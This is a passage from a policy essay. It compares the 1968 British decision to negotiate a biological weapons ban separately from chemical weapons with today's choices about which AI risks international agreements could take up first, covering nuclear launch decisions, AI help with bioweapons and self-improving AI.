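Supporters of the narrow-first approach can answer that governments are free to repair a weak treaty later. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to repair theirs since 1991. At that year's review conference, they set up a group of experts to study the scientific and technical aspects of possible verification measures. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and identified 21 measures, from monitoring publications to inspecting sites. It found that combining some of them could strengthen confidence in the treaty.

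Negotiations on a binding protocol ran from 1995 to 2001. The negotiators had the new chemical treaty as a model, but much of it did not fit biological weapons. They argued about whether inspectors should visit laboratories that nobody had accused of a violation. Russia wanted to define threshold quantities of agents, an idea that works better for chemicals than for organisms that multiply. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying that it would not detect cheating and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. The talks stopped, and no government has revived them.

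For the next 21 years members did not negotiate on verification. The 2022 review conference ended this deadlock by creating a working group on seven subjects, including compliance and verification. Richard Guthrie, who has followed these meetings since 2006, reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that the group decides by consensus and that Iran and Russia had raised objections in its recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. Members also disagreed about export controls. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), some states want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse risky sales.

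By the end of that session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned them that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement in December (Guthrie, *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, CBW Events, 2026). The group opened its last session on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged it in a video message to reach consensus that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt its recommendations (*AI boosting biological weapons threat*, Hürriyet Daily News).

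A successful session would still leave the Convention without inspections. The draft would create another working group, open to all members, to discuss what verification arrangements might be possible and whether they should be binding. Fifty-one years after the treaty entered into force, the hope that governments would add verification once the ban was in place has still not been met.

### If the bans had stayed together

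A joint treaty in 1971 or 1972 could only have been something like the Soviet draft, which banned both biological and chemical weapons without inspections. The United States would almost certainly have refused it, because American officials believed that a closed society could hide large stocks of nerve gas while an open one could not. If the United States had signed, the world would have had a chemical ban on paper twenty years sooner, but the Soviet Union could have violated both the chemical and biological bans.

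Had the two bans stayed together, governments would have waited for a treaty with inspections. Judging by the chemical talks, they could not have finished one much before 1993, and it would have taken effect some years later. The case for waiting is that the biological ban might then have shared the chemical inspectorate. Governments that wanted the chemical provisions would also have had a reason to accept the biological ones in the same package. Because the treaties were separate, the United States could reject the biological protocol in 2001 and keep the chemical treaty. Even a weak system of declarations and visits would have made a programme the size of Biopreparat harder to conceal.

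Meanwhile, for more than twenty years any state could lawfully have developed and stockpiled biological weapons. Nixon's renunciation would have remained a national policy. Without a treaty, such restraint can end, as it did when the United States resumed chemical weapons production in 1987. A president who learned of the Soviet biological programme might well have restarted the American one. It is harder to say how many other countries would have built arsenals. Guthrie gives the Convention a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, but their low military value would have discouraged many governments anyway.

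A joint treaty might also have come later than 1993. The protocol talks on biological weapons failed even though the Cold War was over and negotiators had a finished chemical treaty to use as a model. If one negotiation had covered both kinds of weapon, arguments over laboratory visits and biodefence secrets could have delayed the chemical inspectorate too. The non-aligned states had feared that separating the bans would sacrifice the chemical one to the biological one, but by the 1990s biological weapons were harder to inspect, and the chemical negotiators probably benefited from dealing with their problem separately.

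## Agreeing on part of AI risk first

Writers on AI often cite the Biological Weapons Convention, but they rarely discuss Britain's decision to separate biological from chemical weapons. Most cite the treaty to show that enemies can co-operate. More than 200 public figures, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, and its organisers listed the Convention among the agreements that rivals reached during the Cold War. Others study particular clauses; *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), for example, covers the terms for withdrawal. The Convention has no end date, and a party may withdraw on three months' notice because of "extraordinary events", but none of the 189 parties has done so.

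All this is evidence that a treaty between rivals is possible, but it does not help a government decide which AI risk to take up first. Britain's 1968 proposal is a better precedent for that decision, because Britain had to make the same kind of choice when it separated biological weapons from chemical weapons.

### Proposals for a first agreement

The red-lines campaign comes closest to Britain's approach. Its organisers want governments to agree on a short list of things AI must never do or be used for, and would let scientists and diplomats settle the contents. They left the word "extinction" out of the text because they believed it would have stopped most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote instead about the loss of meaningful human control, which they expected to precede most of the worst outcomes. Chinese and Western scientists had already drawn up such a list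 in Beijing in March 2024. It would rule out, among other things, AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, or that help people build weapons of mass destruction.

The main attraction of starting this way is speed. In July 1969, Mulley told the Commons that dealing with biological weapons first would probably bring "more rapid progress" (Hansard). Governments that disagree about superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) may already agree that no machine should decide to fire a nuclear missile. The red-lines organisers accept Britain's narrow scope but not its reliance on an unverified promise. They want any treaty to include auditable verification and an independent body to oversee it.

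The United States and China have begun with narrow subjects too. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, the US Treasury Secretary said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

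James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, says calls for an international AI agreement are "premature". He argues that governments first need a shared sense of danger, like the one Soviet and American leaders had after the Cuban missile crisis. He discusses a possible promise by China, Russia and the United States not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons, but thinks they are unlikely to make it. He would rather amend existing treaties. The Shenzhen meeting suggests that he underrated the two presidents' willingness to discuss AI, though a one-sentence understanding is much less than the formal agreements he had in mind.

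Other writers would start with a broad agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a plan by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention. Such a treaty sets out general obligations and leaves the details to later protocols, as the UN climate convention does. Villalobos and Maas fear that a separate treaty for each issue would fragment international law on AI. They would list the protocols at the outset, with dates for negotiating them, and create the means of verification at the same time. Britain's approach had no such timetable, since the Biological Weapons Convention set no date for the chemical treaty it promised. A deadline might not have hurried the Cold War negotiators, but other governments could have objected when it was missed.

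Scholefield and her colleagues propose a treaty covering any AI model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation, whatever the model is for. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Regulators can measure computation, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. But the thresholds in the proposals they review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability.

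A few campaigners want to start with the largest risk. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments should ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. If the greatest danger comes from an AI's general ability, banning particular uses might do little to restrain a system that can outwit the people enforcing the bans.

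The main objection to using the Convention as a model is that it lacks verification. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared it with four other international security arrangements. They concluded that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical agencies and that the lack of them had undermined the biological treaty. They expect any AI agreement to need effective verification because AI may be so valuable strategically. The secret Soviet programme supports their view of the Convention. But an unverified ban is most likely to fail when a government badly wants what it has given up, and governments want some dangerous uses of AI less than others.

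### Decisions to launch nuclear weapons

Britain's four premises about biological weapons suggest four questions to ask about any AI risk. Can governments define what they are banning? Would they give it up? Do people abhor it? Would an unverified promise be better than none? The answers take some judgement, but they differ a great deal from one risk to another.

A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons does well on all four. The central case is easy to define because a launch order is a specific act by a small number of people. Borderline cases are harder to define. For example, a president with ten minutes to act on an AI system's warning and recommendation would still formally be making the decision. Negotiators could leave such cases for later, but the ban would then not cover the situation in which AI is most likely to influence a launch.

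Governments would give up little by agreeing not to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders generally want to make that decision themselves. A possible exception is a state that fears a first strike would kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate. Few people would defend letting a machine start a nuclear war, and no leader would gain much popularity by proposing it.

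Inspectors could hardly verify the ban, since no nuclear power would let foreigners examine the software in its command system. But a government that cheated would gain little and bear much of the risk itself. Kissinger accepted a biological weapons ban without verification for similar reasons. Neild's complaint about "cosmetic" treaties also applies here, since a ban that requires governments to give up almost nothing may barely change what they do.

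The Shenzhen understanding could reach well beyond nuclear weapons. AsiaOne says it covers all military decisions that use AI, while Udinmwen says it covers major ones. An unverified promise is much less reliable for these wider uses. Armies have good reasons to want drones that keep working when an enemy jams their radio links, and requiring a human to take part in each decision would make that harder.

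### Help with making biological weapons

A new promise by states not to use AI to develop biological weapons would mostly repeat the Convention and would be no easier to trust. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Convention, and that Russia accuses the United States of the same.

A new agreement could do more about private users. Governments could agree to require AI companies to test their models for dangerous biological abilities and prevent customers from using those abilities. This fits Lewis's preference for building on existing treaties, since the Convention already requires each party to prevent violations on its own territory. Lewis also observes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. These drawbacks are more likely to deter armies than a small group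 willing to die.

The difficulty is defining dangerous help. Lewis mentions American researchers who used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. This is useful medical research, but the same skills could help someone make a weapon. Scholefield and her colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon.

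Researchers could not easily run that trial. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of how much AI helps people develop weapons may breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often test harmless tasks instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also tend to classify what they know about other states' use of AI. In 1969 American officials could draw on decades of their own weapons research when they judged the value of biological weapons. Governments negotiating over AI would know much less about the danger they were trying to limit.

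This candidate meets the other premises fairly well. People abhor biological weapons as much as they did in 1968, and no government openly defends them. Safeguards would place some burden on companies, because they can also frustrate legitimate biologists. But outsiders can check part of the promise by putting questions to the models that companies sell, whereas they had no comparable way to check a Soviet anthrax plant. An agreement on testing would be useful even if it could not be fully verified, as long as governments did not mistake it for control over secret state programmes.

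### AI that improves itself

American politicians are debating both a broad ban on AI and a narrow one. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would permanently ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains, or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the United States should also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

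In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Marcus wants an AI agency and would consider a temporary pause, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar called in November for something smaller, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support the bill.

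Others had also singled out this risk. Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress treats automated AI research as a danger serious and urgent enough for Congress to act on.

Casar's narrower bill resembles Britain's 1968 proposal, but he chose his subject for a different reason. Britain started with weapons its allies and rivals could do without, while Casar has started with what he considers most dangerous, and AI companies very much want it.

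The ban would be hard to define. When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the broad bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, as Reason's critical article notes. The bill instead forbids systems with any of six warning signs, beginning with the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate such research, so a bill using this definition could outlaw products already in use. Legislators might instead require human approval at certain stages of development, but this would slow an AI system very little if the engineer approved everything it proposed.

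The leading developers would not readily give it up either. The same article cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. China may be no more willing. Lewis thinks its government believes it can manage the risks without a pause, and that it might enter negotiations to slow the United States down.

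Many people fear self-improving AI, but few find it as repugnant as biological weapons. There is also no clear line between AI self-improvement and ordinary work, such as an engineer using an AI system to speed up an experiment.

An unverified international promise could be worse than none, because a country that kept its word might fall far behind one that cheated and not know it until too late. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on advanced AI development. Measuring the computation developers use would help, but it would not be enough if AI systems improved themselves mainly by finding more efficient algorithms. By Britain's reasoning, self-improving AI resembles the chemical weapons of 1968, which governments valued too much to give up without adequate verification.

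Casar's supporters have two good answers. Courts and investigators can enforce a law within the United States, so Congress need not rely on trust. Nixon also renounced biological weapons before there was a treaty. But his advisers thought those weapons had little military value, while an American ban on self-improving AI would give up a real advantage before China had agreed to anything. The case for the ban therefore depends on the size of the danger. If self-improvement could lead quickly to AI that nobody controls, legislators have reason to start there even though it is hard.

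### One technology with many uses

The United States could close its biological weapons programme in 1969 and keep its chemical one because the two had separate budgets and weapons. Nobody can divide a general AI model this way, because the same model may write software, explain how viruses spread and advise an army officer. A company can train it to refuse certain requests, but much of the knowledge needed to answer them is also useful for harmless work.

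This difference is serious, but the negotiators of the biological weapons ban faced a milder version of it with microbes, and they dealt with it by making the ban depend on purpose. Governments can write a similar rule for particular uses of AI. For example, a ban on letting AI make launch decisions would apply to the chain of command, whichever model an army bought. A ban on self-improving AI would have to separate one ability from the rest of a model, which is much harder.

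The part that governments leave out may also undermine the part they agree on. American stocks of nerve gas did not make it easier for anyone to grow plague bacteria. But if companies keep making general models more capable, they will probably become more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards will have to improve at the same rate. This is the best argument for starting with a general threshold such as the one Scholefield and her colleagues propose. The argument applies less to launch decisions, because a government can keep humans in charge of those however capable the models become.

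### Private companies and a faster timetable

In 1969 governments owned the arsenals they were negotiating about, but today private companies build the most capable AI models, so a government that signed a treaty would have to make its companies obey it. The companies would probably resist inspections that exposed their methods. Concern about commercial secrets helped to defeat the biological verification protocol in 2001, and Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept openness about AI only in proportion to the risks they see. The British and American AI safety institutes have nevertheless jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A treaty would also have to give auditors access to models that companies use internally and never release.

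Delay may be the more serious problem. The narrow treaty Britain proposed in 1968 took more than six years to enter into force, and the chemical weapons treaty took two decades more. Scholefield and her colleagues cite some researchers who would revise computation thresholds as often as every couple of months. If governments agreed on an easy AI ban now and took twenty years to agree on the harder ones, the later treaties would probably come after the developments they were meant to prevent.

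The pace of AI favours narrow agreements that a few governments can conclude in months and that set dates for the next ones. It does not by itself favour starting with a broad treaty, which could be just as slow. Lewis also recommends keeping the number of participants small. Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI at a single meeting, but they did not agree on terms, so each government can decide for itself what human involvement means.
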